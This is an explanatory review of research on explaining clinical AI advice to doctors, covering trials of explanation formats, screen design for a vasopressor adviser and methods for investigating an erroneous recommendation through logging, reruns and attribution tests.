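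The reasoning seems to have worked mainly by making good advice more convincing. Radiologists who saw it were more likely to follow right diagnoses than those who saw the short answer, especially when the explanation contained an error, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. That fits the comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which may have looked so complete that radiologists stopped considering other possibilities, but not the comparison with the short answer. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so there was no synergy here either.

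The two trials tested different kinds of explanation. In the skin trial, a language model wrote reasons for another model's prediction. In the radiology trial, the language model wrote the reasoning that led to its own answer, which may give a doctor more to check. Both trials used versions of GPT-4, so explanations from today's much stronger models could have different effects.

### Earlier diagnostic experiments

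Before language models, researchers mostly tested explanations that marked part of an image or compared it with other images. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, describes a 2023 trial in which 457 clinicians in 13 US states were asked to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases, and 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias. Explanations ought to be especially useful for these predictions, because they could show that a model is relying on the wrong thing.

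*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. This gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it does not show how much the explanation added. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

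*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a trial in which 116 clinicians examined skin images in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with its diagnosis and an explanation. The software looked for recognised signs of melanoma and diagnosed the disease if it found at least two. Its explanation named those signs and outlined them on the image, so it reflected the rule that produced the diagnosis. Clinicians were more confident and trusted the software more when they saw the explanations. But Xu and colleagues note that the trial found no significant difference in clinicians' accuracy between AI with explanations and AI without them.

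In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong on two. One group saw local explanations, boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw what the researchers called global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

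| | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison with a typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes led to better decisions when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference was not significant, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when they saw boxes. Faster agreement is useful when the advice is right, but physicians also agreed faster when it was wrong. Every physician saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either was better than no explanation.

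### The evidence in favour of explanations

Positive results need the same scrutiny as disappointing ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the trial tested only correct advice, so any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked helpful. The trial therefore cannot show whether the explanations helped people judge when to rely on the AI.

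Small samples are another problem. Gambetti and colleagues found that evaluations typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. In those evaluations, explanations generally raised trust and confidence but often made the clinicians' work more mentally demanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

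The null result in one of those eight also calls for some caution. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The added gain with the heat map was not statistically significant, but a group this small could easily miss a real improvement of one or two points. However, the heat map always came last, so practice may have contributed to even that small gain.

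The lung lesion study that Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of post-hoc explanations is harder to dismiss. Radiologists who saw saliency maps were more accurate overall, more likely to follow right predictions, and more likely to overrule wrong ones. In the terms used for the invented scans, the maps raised both *r* and *k*, which is how an explanation could help a team achieve synergy.

A saliency map may work well for lung lesions because it shows the radiologist where to look for the lesion herself. A list of the inputs behind a vasopressor dose doesn't let a doctor check the advice as directly. But showing doctors where to look is not enough to protect against errors. The boxes on the chest X-rays also did this, and the physicians who saw them were right less than a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong.

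## Building explanation into the normal workflow

A hospital that installs an AI adviser has to decide whether to show explanations, when the advice appears, how much detail is visible at once, whether the software suggests one treatment or several, and what happens when its confidence is low. Each choice guards against a different mistake, and most of them take some of the doctor's time.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

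A doctor who sees the software's answer first may anchor on it, starting from that answer and adjusting too little. The usual remedy is to have her record her own view before she sees the software's.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI findings to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while others saw them only after making a provisional reading, which they could then revise. The second group agreed with the AI less often than the first, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They rarely revised their provisional readings. Recording a provisional reading did not make the work take longer.

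The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it led to avoidable errors. But the radiologists who saw its output from the start did only marginally better, because they also accepted its errors.

Making an assessment before seeing the AI's output protects doctors from anchoring on the software, but they may anchor on their own judgment instead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were correct. The rate of automation bias in the study was only about 7%.

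With a language model, it made less difference whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after answering. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% without AI and 82% after seeing its analysis. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

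The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The software had instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it received the case and the answers together. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analysed matching cases without seeing any answers. A doctor might take such agreement as confirmation when the software is partly repeating her own opinion.

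It is safer for the software to finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for such a workflow, in which the model ranks the possible diagnoses, gives evidence for and against each, and only then prompts the clinician to share her reasoning.

Advice can also arrive early enough for the doctor to ask the patient more questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions during the conversation. That study, too, found signs of overreliance.

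A doctor may change an answer after seeing the AI's output without having rethought the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. They sometimes changed a mammogram's category because the AI had flagged something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

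### Always visible or on request

Designers can also give the doctor time to think by making her ask for the AI's advice or wait for it to load. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing. According to the earlier research that Fogliato and colleagues review, these measures improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but decisions took longer.

A crowded screen can also hide the one fact that matters, and showing the explanation only on request addresses this problem. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level screen for software that recommends ventilator settings. The first level shows the recommendation, its certainty, and a warning if any of the patient's values are highly unusual. The second level lists the available data, how much each input mattered,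 and simplified rules that approximate the calculation.

Four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses tried a mock-up. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second useful, but the nurses thought it was too detailed. The researchers had not yet connected the screen to an algorithm, so they could not test whether it improved decisions.

A doctor who has no doubts about a recommendation has no reason to open an explanation that appears only on request. In the vasopressor case, a doctor who already trusted the dose would miss a second-level note that the adviser does not account for heart valves. Anything that should raise doubt therefore belongs on the first level, and the remaining details can appear when she asks for them.

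### Evidence for and against several options

Most explanations give reasons for an answer the software has already produced. If the answer is wrong, the reasons can still sound convincing, as they did when a language model gave reasons for mistaken diagnoses of melanoma.

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The doctor chooses which possibilities to consider, and the software shows the evidence for and against each without recommending one. She could ask for the evidence for and against raising the vasopressor dose, and for and against leaving it alone, instead of asking why the adviser recommends raising it.

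In *Designing for Complementarity*, Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) worked with clinicians and technicians on a prototype for thyroid disease. It supports the clinician's own diagnostic reasoning with feature importance scores, similar past cases, and examples of how different test results would change the diagnosis. They did not measure whether the prototype led to better diagnoses.

The GPT-4 system that Everett and colleagues tested had some of the same features. It combined the physician's diagnoses with its own in one table and listed supporting and conflicting evidence for each. In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for the better result in their trial, which is plausible because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the trials had different participants,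 and neither randomly assigned physicians to structured or ordinary GPT-4.

Evaluative AI is also more demanding for the doctor, who has to think of the right possibilities and weigh the evidence herself. If she never considers that the valve might matter, she may not ask about it.

### Three ways to give imperfect advice

In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues reported an experiment on whether less directive advice protects doctors from an adviser's mistakes. They recruited 228 US critical care physicians and gave each four to six complex sepsis cases, with 14 to 16 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment per case. Five sepsis experts had rated every option, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

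The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice:

- **Recommended treatment:** the option with the lowest death rate among similar past patients.
- **Options to consider:** the two or three options with the lowest death rates.
- **Options to avoid:** the one to three options with the highest death rates.

Each physician also decided one case without advice. The last column of the table estimates how often physicians would have chosen optimally if they had always followed the advice.

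| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a plain recommendation, even though following it every time would have led to far worse decisions than having no advice. They did significantly better with it than with a list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less directive formats to leave more room for independent reasoning.

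The advantage over no advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that any of the formats helps. In the originally planned analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, the recommendation also did better than the options to avoid, but the difference was only just significant.

### How poor advice can help

Sivaraman and colleagues examined how the physicians had overcome poor recommendations. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one. Compared with physicians without advice, those given a good recommendation chose these neighbouring treatments less often (21.3% compared with 48.7%), and those given a poor one chose them more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%). The second difference was not statistically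 significant on its own, but the contrast between the two differences was. When the advice was poor, the neighbouring treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

One patient was a previously healthy woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The software could not have recommended such a plan because its list of treatments contained no conditional ones.

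Sivaraman and colleagues think unexpected advice made physicians reconsider the patient and then adapt the recommendation. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that it made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

If this is right, counting how often doctors accept or reject advice misses one of its main effects. Testing the software alone would also not show whether a bad recommendation helped by sending the doctor back to the patient, or whether a good one made no difference because she would have done the same thing anyway.

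The doctors may also have simply compromised between their own plans and the software's. Suppose the best plan is a moderate amount of fluid, the doctor intends to give a lot, and the software recommends none. If she compromises, she will reach the right answer without any new insight. The same habit would hurt the patient if her own plan had been right. The experiment had only six cases, so the results may depend on whether the best treatments happened to lie between the doctors' plans and the software's recommendations.

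When the software recommended a treatment, the physicians chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) also found that doctors use advice selectively. Nine primary care physicians working on their own followed guidelines 50.5% of the time, and most of their lapses were omitted tests, treatments or safety checks. After reviewing an AI's recommendations, they followed the guidelines 70.0% of the time. One physician rejected the AI's suggestion to start a thyroid drug before confirmatory tests but accepted the appropriate tests and safety checks it suggested. Advice may be especially useful for omissions, since the doctor only needs a reminder and can check it herself.

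Neither study measured patient outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

### Which information changes a doctor's reasoning

Before the sepsis experiment, members of the same group had studied how individual pieces of information, which they call "reasoning cues", affect a doctor's thinking (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*). They followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis patients. The doctors saw different combinations of eight cues.

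A list of the features that made a patient typical of similar cases did not visibly influence anyone. A similar list, given as an explanation, barely affected prescribing in the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues.

Unusual features did affect the doctors' reasoning. For one patient, the screen flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan had shown no significant problem. The flag prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to look for other evidence, though it did not itself recommend a treatment. These four decided that the valve was no longer a concern and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

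Just mentioning a treatment could also prompt doctors to consider it. One man had probably received too much fluid, and 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, considered giving them. Only one of the six doctors without AI did. Doctors also abandoned plans when they learned that few of their peers had chosen the same ones. This could prevent a mistake that few others would make, but it could equally lead a doctor to abandon a good plan for an unusual patient.

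Some screens let doctors select a treatment and see how similar patients had fared on it, which is close to evaluative AI. The software gave no answer if fewer than 10 of the 100 most similar patients had received that treatment. This safeguard was sensible, but it frustrated some doctors because they got no results for the treatments that interested them most.

The study shows how cues can enter a doctor's reasoning but not which ones improve decisions. Only five or six doctors saw each screen for a given patient, and the researchers did not score their choices.

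### Uncertainty and warnings that a patient is out of scope

An AI adviser can fail because the evidence is finely balanced or because the patient is unlike anyone in its training data. A confidence score may help with the first problem but can be misleading for the second, because a model can produce a high score even when its training data provides no basis for one.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes research by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI outperformed most of them. The assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice worsened performance. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure.

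Withholding uncertain advice is also risky, because clinicians inexperienced with AI tended to undertreat patients when software withheld its predictions. An explicit message, such as "No recommendation: too few similar patients", might keep them from taking a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is well, but this would need testing.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that software could flag complex cases, for instance when several very different treatments look plausible. Their system finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. A warning needs care because a computer can always find the 100 nearest patients, even if none is a good match. The screen would have to show how similar the patients are, as well as how many there are.

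A warning about unusual values can only cover data that the model receives. If the vasopressor adviser has no input for valve disease, the leaking valve will never trigger a warning. A list of the data available to the model lets the doctor notice what is missing.

### What clinicians ask for

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses said explanations mattered most for complex or unfamiliar cases, and less once they had learned to trust a tool. They also thought explanations could prompt safety checks when clinicians were overloaded.

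The researchers showed clinicians two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same correct alert. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. The clinicians were not very concerned as long as the alert was accurate. Their view is reasonable for deciding whether to visit a patient, but a wrong reason could matter a great deal when choosing a treatment.

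Other interviews produced similar findings. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, the five clinicians who considered a sepsis scenario saw little use for AI in routine first steps but were more open to it for vasopressors and continuing fluid treatment. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven intensive care clinicians in Bristol. These clinicians wanted evidence for recommendations and layers of detail that would not add to their mental load. They also stressed what they learn by looking at the patient from the end of the bed, much of which is never entered into the computer.

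These requests can help designers avoid screens that nobody will use, but they are weak evidence of benefit. The poor match between doctors' ratings and their prescribing already suggested this. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, physicians' usability ratings did not differ significantly between the three formats, but the quality of their decisions did. Twenty-three participants asked for a causal explanation of the advice, though the experiment did not test whether one would help.

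### When there is no time to read

An explanation can only help a doctor who has time to examine it. In *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro argues that errors in explanations are hard to spot at a glance, so an explanation could harm patients in an emergency by making bad advice look well founded. He suggests that in such cases a well-designed system without explanations might be ethically preferable to a poorly designed one with them. His argument draws on interviews with software engineers in cardiology and an ethical analysis, not on a comparison of patients' outcomes.

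The time clinicians have for each case varies widely. Physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, while those working with GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues took more than ten minutes. Ten minutes may be acceptable for a puzzling diagnosis but not for a patient whose blood pressure is falling fast.

Much emergency care follows protocols, and an explanation may add little in those cases. One intensive care doctor in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* said that delaying treatment at the first suspicion of sepsis was probably much more harmful than being "heavy handed up front". Harder choices, such as how to withdraw several treatments as a patient recovers, tend to come later, when the team may have time to discuss them.

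For urgent decisions, the hospital can do most of the explaining in advance. It can teach staff which patients the software handles badly and require a second person's approval for doses outside set limits. The screen then needs to show only the recommendation and, at most, one short warning. If the software cannot make a confident recommendation, it can direct the doctor to the standard protocol. The hospital can keep the full explanation available for the next dose and for any later investigation.

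Removing AI advice when clinicians are under time pressure could also be a mistake. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure clearly reduced pathologists' performance when they worked alone, but the decline was less evident with AI support.

### A screen for the vasopressor case

A better screen might have shown the doctor that the suggestion for the patient with the leaking valve was abnormal. She would first enter the dose she intended to give, which takes little extra time because she has to choose one anyway. She would then see the first four items below and could press a button to see the last one. The figures are invented.

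| Item | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | Raise noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.40 micrograms per kg per minute. You planned no change. |
| **Conflict** | Mean blood pressure is 95, measured 4 minutes ago. The target is 65. |
| **Missing information** | This adviser does not use heart valve disease, which is on this patient's problem list. |
| **Similar patients** | Only 3 of the 100 most similar patients had a dose increase at this blood pressure. |
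| **On request** | The most important inputs, and the evidence for and against lower doses. |

The conflict warning could come from a simple rule that compares the patient's blood pressure with the target. It might be the most effective item on the screen, even though it would not explain how the adviser works. The line about missing information explains something about the recommendation, and it would be useful even if the patient's blood pressure were normal.

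Software could produce that line by comparing the patient's diagnoses with the adviser's inputs. But the line would not appear if a doctor had found the leak that morning and recorded it only in a scan report. Intensive care patients also have many diagnoses, and doctors would soon ignore a list of every one missing from the adviser's inputs. Specialists would have to limit the list to conditions that change how a patient responds to the drug.

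Even a well-chosen warning would sometimes appear beside a good recommendation. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a warning that led the doctor to reject half of the bad suggestions would do more harm than good if she also rejected more than about 13% of the good ones. To find out whether the screen helps on balance, researchers would have to compare it with showing the recommendation alone, using both safe and unsafe doses.

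## Investigating one aberrant suggestion

Suppose the hospital has no such screen. At noon, the adviser recommends raising noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.40 micrograms per kg per minute for the patient with the leaking valve, and lists "high lactate" and "low urine output" as the main reasons. The doctor signs the order. Forty minutes later, fluid is building up in the patient's lungs, and the team lowers the dose. The patient recovers, and the hospital wants to know why the software recommended the increase.

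Anyone investigating an aberrant suggestion has few published investigations to use as a model. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, is examining AI tools that listen to consultations and write the notes, but its findings are not expected until summer 2027 (HSSIB, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*). In the United States, no central system tracks how often clinical AI tools make errors, according to the patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026). ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong, and 35% were unsure whether they had.

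An investigator therefore has to borrow methods from software engineering, proposals for investigating AI incidents, and the few hospitals that have kept detailed records of what their models did.

### Preserving the record

Evidence can disappear within hours. The developer may update the model overnight, staff may correct the chart, and servers may delete old logs automatically. The hospital should copy the logged inputs and outputs, ask the developer to keep the exact version of the model, and save the screen and data feed settings. It should do this before anyone repairs the fault, because a repair can erase the conditions that produced it.

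Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If a complaint reached the hospital after five weeks, the records could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store records for a default period, extend it when an investigation becomes necessary, and keep records longer wherever incidents are more likely or could be more serious.

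Even a quickly started investigation may be too late for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that the text an agent worked from may exist only before or during the run. If an agent read a nurse's draft note and the nurse then rewrote it, investigators could recover the draft only if the software had saved a copy during the run.

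### Rebuilding the inputs and the screen

The investigator then needs the values the model received, which may differ from those in the chart. In this case, the chart gives the patient's lactate as 2.0 millimoles per litre, which is close to normal. The adviser's log contains a lactate of 18.

A new blood analyser on the ward reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre, and 18 in that unit equals 2.0 millimoles per litre. The chart software converts the result, but the adviser's data feed does not. A lactate of 18 millimoles per litre is rare but possible in a dying patient, so a check for impossible values would not have caught the error.

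Other differences between chart and model are harder to spot. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that people who prepare data for research may correct errors by hand, while a live model still receives them. An investigator who used the cleaned data could find nothing wrong. Software may also fill gaps silently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, in the hospital system that trained its own copy of the second Epic model, the software replaced missing oxygen values with "room air". If data for a patient on extra oxygen failed to arrive, that model would therefore have treated the patient as needing none.

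The investigator also has to exclude any data added to the record after the suggestion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that an alert may prompt staff to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and that those orders may affect the score. Including such orders would mix the data that led to the alert with the staff's response to it.

Reconstructing what the screen showed matters as much as reconstructing the inputs. The doctor saw the words "high lactate", which are unremarkable in a patient with sepsis, but never saw the number 18.

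### Rerunning the same version

The investigator now gives the stored inputs to the same version of the adviser, with the same settings. If it recommends 0.40 again, she has reproduced the fault and can experiment on it. If it recommends something else, the reconstruction is wrong somewhere, perhaps because she has the wrong version or is missing an input, and explaining the new output would not explain the old one.

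If the developer has already replaced the model, rerunning the case on the new version shows only whether the same advice could recur. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs for every new version, covering its training data and the surrounding code, and to give investigators secure access to the old version when an incident is serious enough. For models that keep learning while in use, the hospital would need a saved copy of the model's state as well as a version number.

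Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,766 recorded runs of a language model that read patients' records to answer questions for sepsis quality reports. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was close to complete for facts such as pregnancy, but fell to 86.4% when the model had to identify infections from free-text notes.

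One rerun proves little. If a language model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, an investigator who reruns it 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing that answer. With 60 reruns, the chance falls to about 5%. Saving the random seed and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary, makes a closer reconstruction possible. Without them, the investigator can estimate how often the model gives such answers but may be unable to recreate the one the doctor saw.

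Without the original output, it may be impossible to establish what a model advised. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after reading in ChatGPT that chloride could be swapped for bromide. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and then began to hallucinate. His doctors had no copy of the conversation and could only narrow the model down to ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. This makes his account plausible, but the wording and any warnings he saw are lost. The doctors wrote, in a passage that The Jerusalem Post quotes, that "we will never be able to know with certainty" what the output was. The man was using ChatGPT on his own, but a hospital that had not logged its language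 model's advice would have the same difficulty.

### Turning attributions into hypotheses

After reproducing the fault, the investigator can run SHAP on the noon recommendation. Suppose the average recommended dose is 0.12, and the scores are +0.17 for lactate, +0.08 for urine output, +0.06 for the number of lactate tests in the past six hours and −0.03 for blood pressure. The average and the scores add up to 0.40.

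Attribution scores suggest where to look, but they need checking for reasons beyond the general problem of whether attribution methods are faithful. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that one calculated input to its bedside monitoring system had the same value for every possible patient. That input could not have influenced any prediction, so any attribution to it was meaningless.

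Four explanations would fit the evidence so far, and each calls for a different test:

- **A wrong unit.** The adviser treated a normal lactate as an extreme one. The investigator can correct the value and rerun the model.
- **A learned shortcut.** Doctors repeat lactate tests when they are worried, so the adviser may have learned to treat frequent testing as a sign of danger. This patient had four tests in six hours because staff were learning to use the new analyser. The investigator can change the count to one and leave everything else alone.
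- **A missing heart scan.** The adviser has no input for valve disease, so there is no value to change. The investigator has to compare its advice for past patients who had a leaking valve with its advice for similar patients who did not.
- **An unfamiliar type of patient.** The investigator can count how many people in the training data had sepsis, a leaking valve and raised blood pressure. If there were only two or three, the adviser had almost nothing to learn from.

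### Testing the hypotheses

The table shows the dose the adviser recommends when the investigator changes the lactate value, the number of tests, or both. All other inputs stay as they were at noon.

| Lactate given to the adviser | Four recent tests | One recent test |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (as received) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 (corrected) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Correcting the lactate removes 0.20 of the 0.30 increase, so the unit error explains most of it. Changing only the number of tests removes 0.06. Making both changes removes the whole increase, because frequent testing has more effect once the lactate is normal. An investigator who tested each change only on its own would have explained 0.26 of the increase and left 0.04 unexplained.

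Here, the investigator learns more from the value that the adviser should have received than from software that searches for the smallest change. Such software might have found that a lactate of 11 would have kept the dose below some limit, but nobody had measured a lactate of 11.

Even with both corrections, the adviser would have left the dose at 0.10. Many specialists would have lowered the dose because the patient's blood pressure was well above the target. The missing valve information or the scarcity of similar patients may explain this remaining fault, and repairing the data feed would not fix it.

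Searching for similar cases shows how far the problem extends. Suppose the hospital finds 60 recommendations that used lactate values from the new analyser, 24 of them for a higher dose. After the investigator corrects the unit and reruns all 60, only 9 of the 24 are still for a higher dose. The other 15 patients may have received too much of the drug, and someone should check their records.

Rerunning the same patients is better evidence than comparing the weeks before and after the analyser arrived, because sicker patients might have started coming in at the same time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this distinction between a fault in the data pipeline and a change in the population. It also notes that tracing a value back through the pipeline can identify the faulty component but not its effect on the model. If tracing finds a wrong unit, a rerun is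 still needed to show whether it changed the dose.

Companies outside medicine use the same approach. In a worked example in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a business finds that its software is suddenly making 22% more special offers to keep customers from leaving. The team checks the model and the customers' ages, then traces the suspicious input to a table affected by a recent software release. Rerunning the model on data saved before the release brings the number of offers back to normal. Such faults can last a long time, and an engineer interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) discovered only after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of the data.

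### A shortcut in a Swiss intensive care unit

The closest real counterpart to the learned shortcut comes from the University Hospital of Bern, where Noori and colleagues logged a model called BEACON that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor might have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery when it reflected old data.

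The developers had tested for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one. But they had excluded the times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

The pattern does not quite prove that BEACON responds to the age of the lactate result. Doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, and those patients may also have had better readings on other inputs. Rerunning the model on the same patients with only the age of the lactate result changed would show whether that age affects its output.

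### What the software has to record at run-time

None of these tests would be possible without records made before anyone knew there would be an incident.

| What to log | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each measurement | They have to work from the chart, which shows a lactate of 2.0 and hides the unit error. Without the times, they also cannot tell whether a result was out of date. |
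| Model version and settings | They cannot tell whether a rerun tests the software that gave the advice. |
| Output | They have nothing to compare a rerun with, as in the bromide case. |
| Explanation displayed | They can calculate new reasons but do not know which ones the doctor saw. |
| User's action | They cannot tell whether the advice affected treatment. |
| Reason for an override | They lose what the clinician knew and the model did not, such as the state of the valve. |

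The MedLog protocol proposed by Noori and colleagues can record all of these. The software starts a record when it calls the model, so a record exists even if the model fails. It adds the output, the user's feedback and the patient's outcome as they become available. Attribution scores go in an optional field. In *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, Ahmed, Okesanya and colleagues (2025) go further and call for continuously logging predictions with their LIME or SHAP explanations.

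Detailed logs take up space and contain sensitive information. The Bern unit produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or about a thousand per patient. MedLog lets hospitals store a reference to a value instead of the value, which saves space and limits exposure. But if the reference points to a chart entry that someone later corrects, the investigator will see the corrected value instead of the original. For inputs that staff can edit, a hospital needs either a copy or a permanent history of changes.

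The clinician's reasons are the hardest item to collect because software can log everything else automatically. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, recommends logging overrides and what happened afterwards, but this is far from routine even in research. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that none of the 11 studies it reviewed reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

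### Why the doctor followed the advice

The log shows that the doctor signed the order 25 seconds after the recommendation appeared. It doesn't record her reasoning, so the investigator has to ask her, preferably before she has heard about the unit error. She might say that she had planned to keep the dose at 0.10, saw "high lactate" and assumed a new result had come in. She might also say that the adviser had been right all week and that she was covering two units.

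If the clinician had rejected the advice, the investigator should still ask why. An override with the reason "severe valve leak, pressure already high" would have revealed a weakness in the adviser without harm to the patient.

The investigator has to judge these answers knowing how the case ended, and that knowledge can change the judgment. At a Vietnamese hospital, Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that warns when tetanus is getting worse. As one patient's disease became severe, clinicians confirmed eight alerts as correct and dismissed or were unsure about five others. The researchers later counted those five as valid because the patient got worse within six hours. Another 20 alerts were false.

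Someone who works backwards from the patient's decline will find five missed warnings, but the clinicians had to pick those five out of 33 alerts, most of them false, without knowing what would happen next.

To limit this hindsight, investigators can show the reconstructed noon screen to several doctors who do not know the outcome, mixed in with cases in which similar advice was sound. If six out of ten accept the dose, blaming the doctor who signed the order makes little sense, and retraining her would leave the next patient at the same risk. The reviewers should have the same information she had and about as much time. Even so, they will probably be more suspicious than a doctor on an ordinary shift, because they know the cases are under review.

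### Causes of the output and causes of the incident

The investigator can now explain why the adviser recommended 0.40, but she still has to explain how the recommendation reached the patient. HSSIB argues in *Building a safer future for patients* that examining algorithms in isolation will not reveal the risks of AI in healthcare, and that investigators must also look at how hospitals buy, install and monitor the technology, and how clinicians use it.

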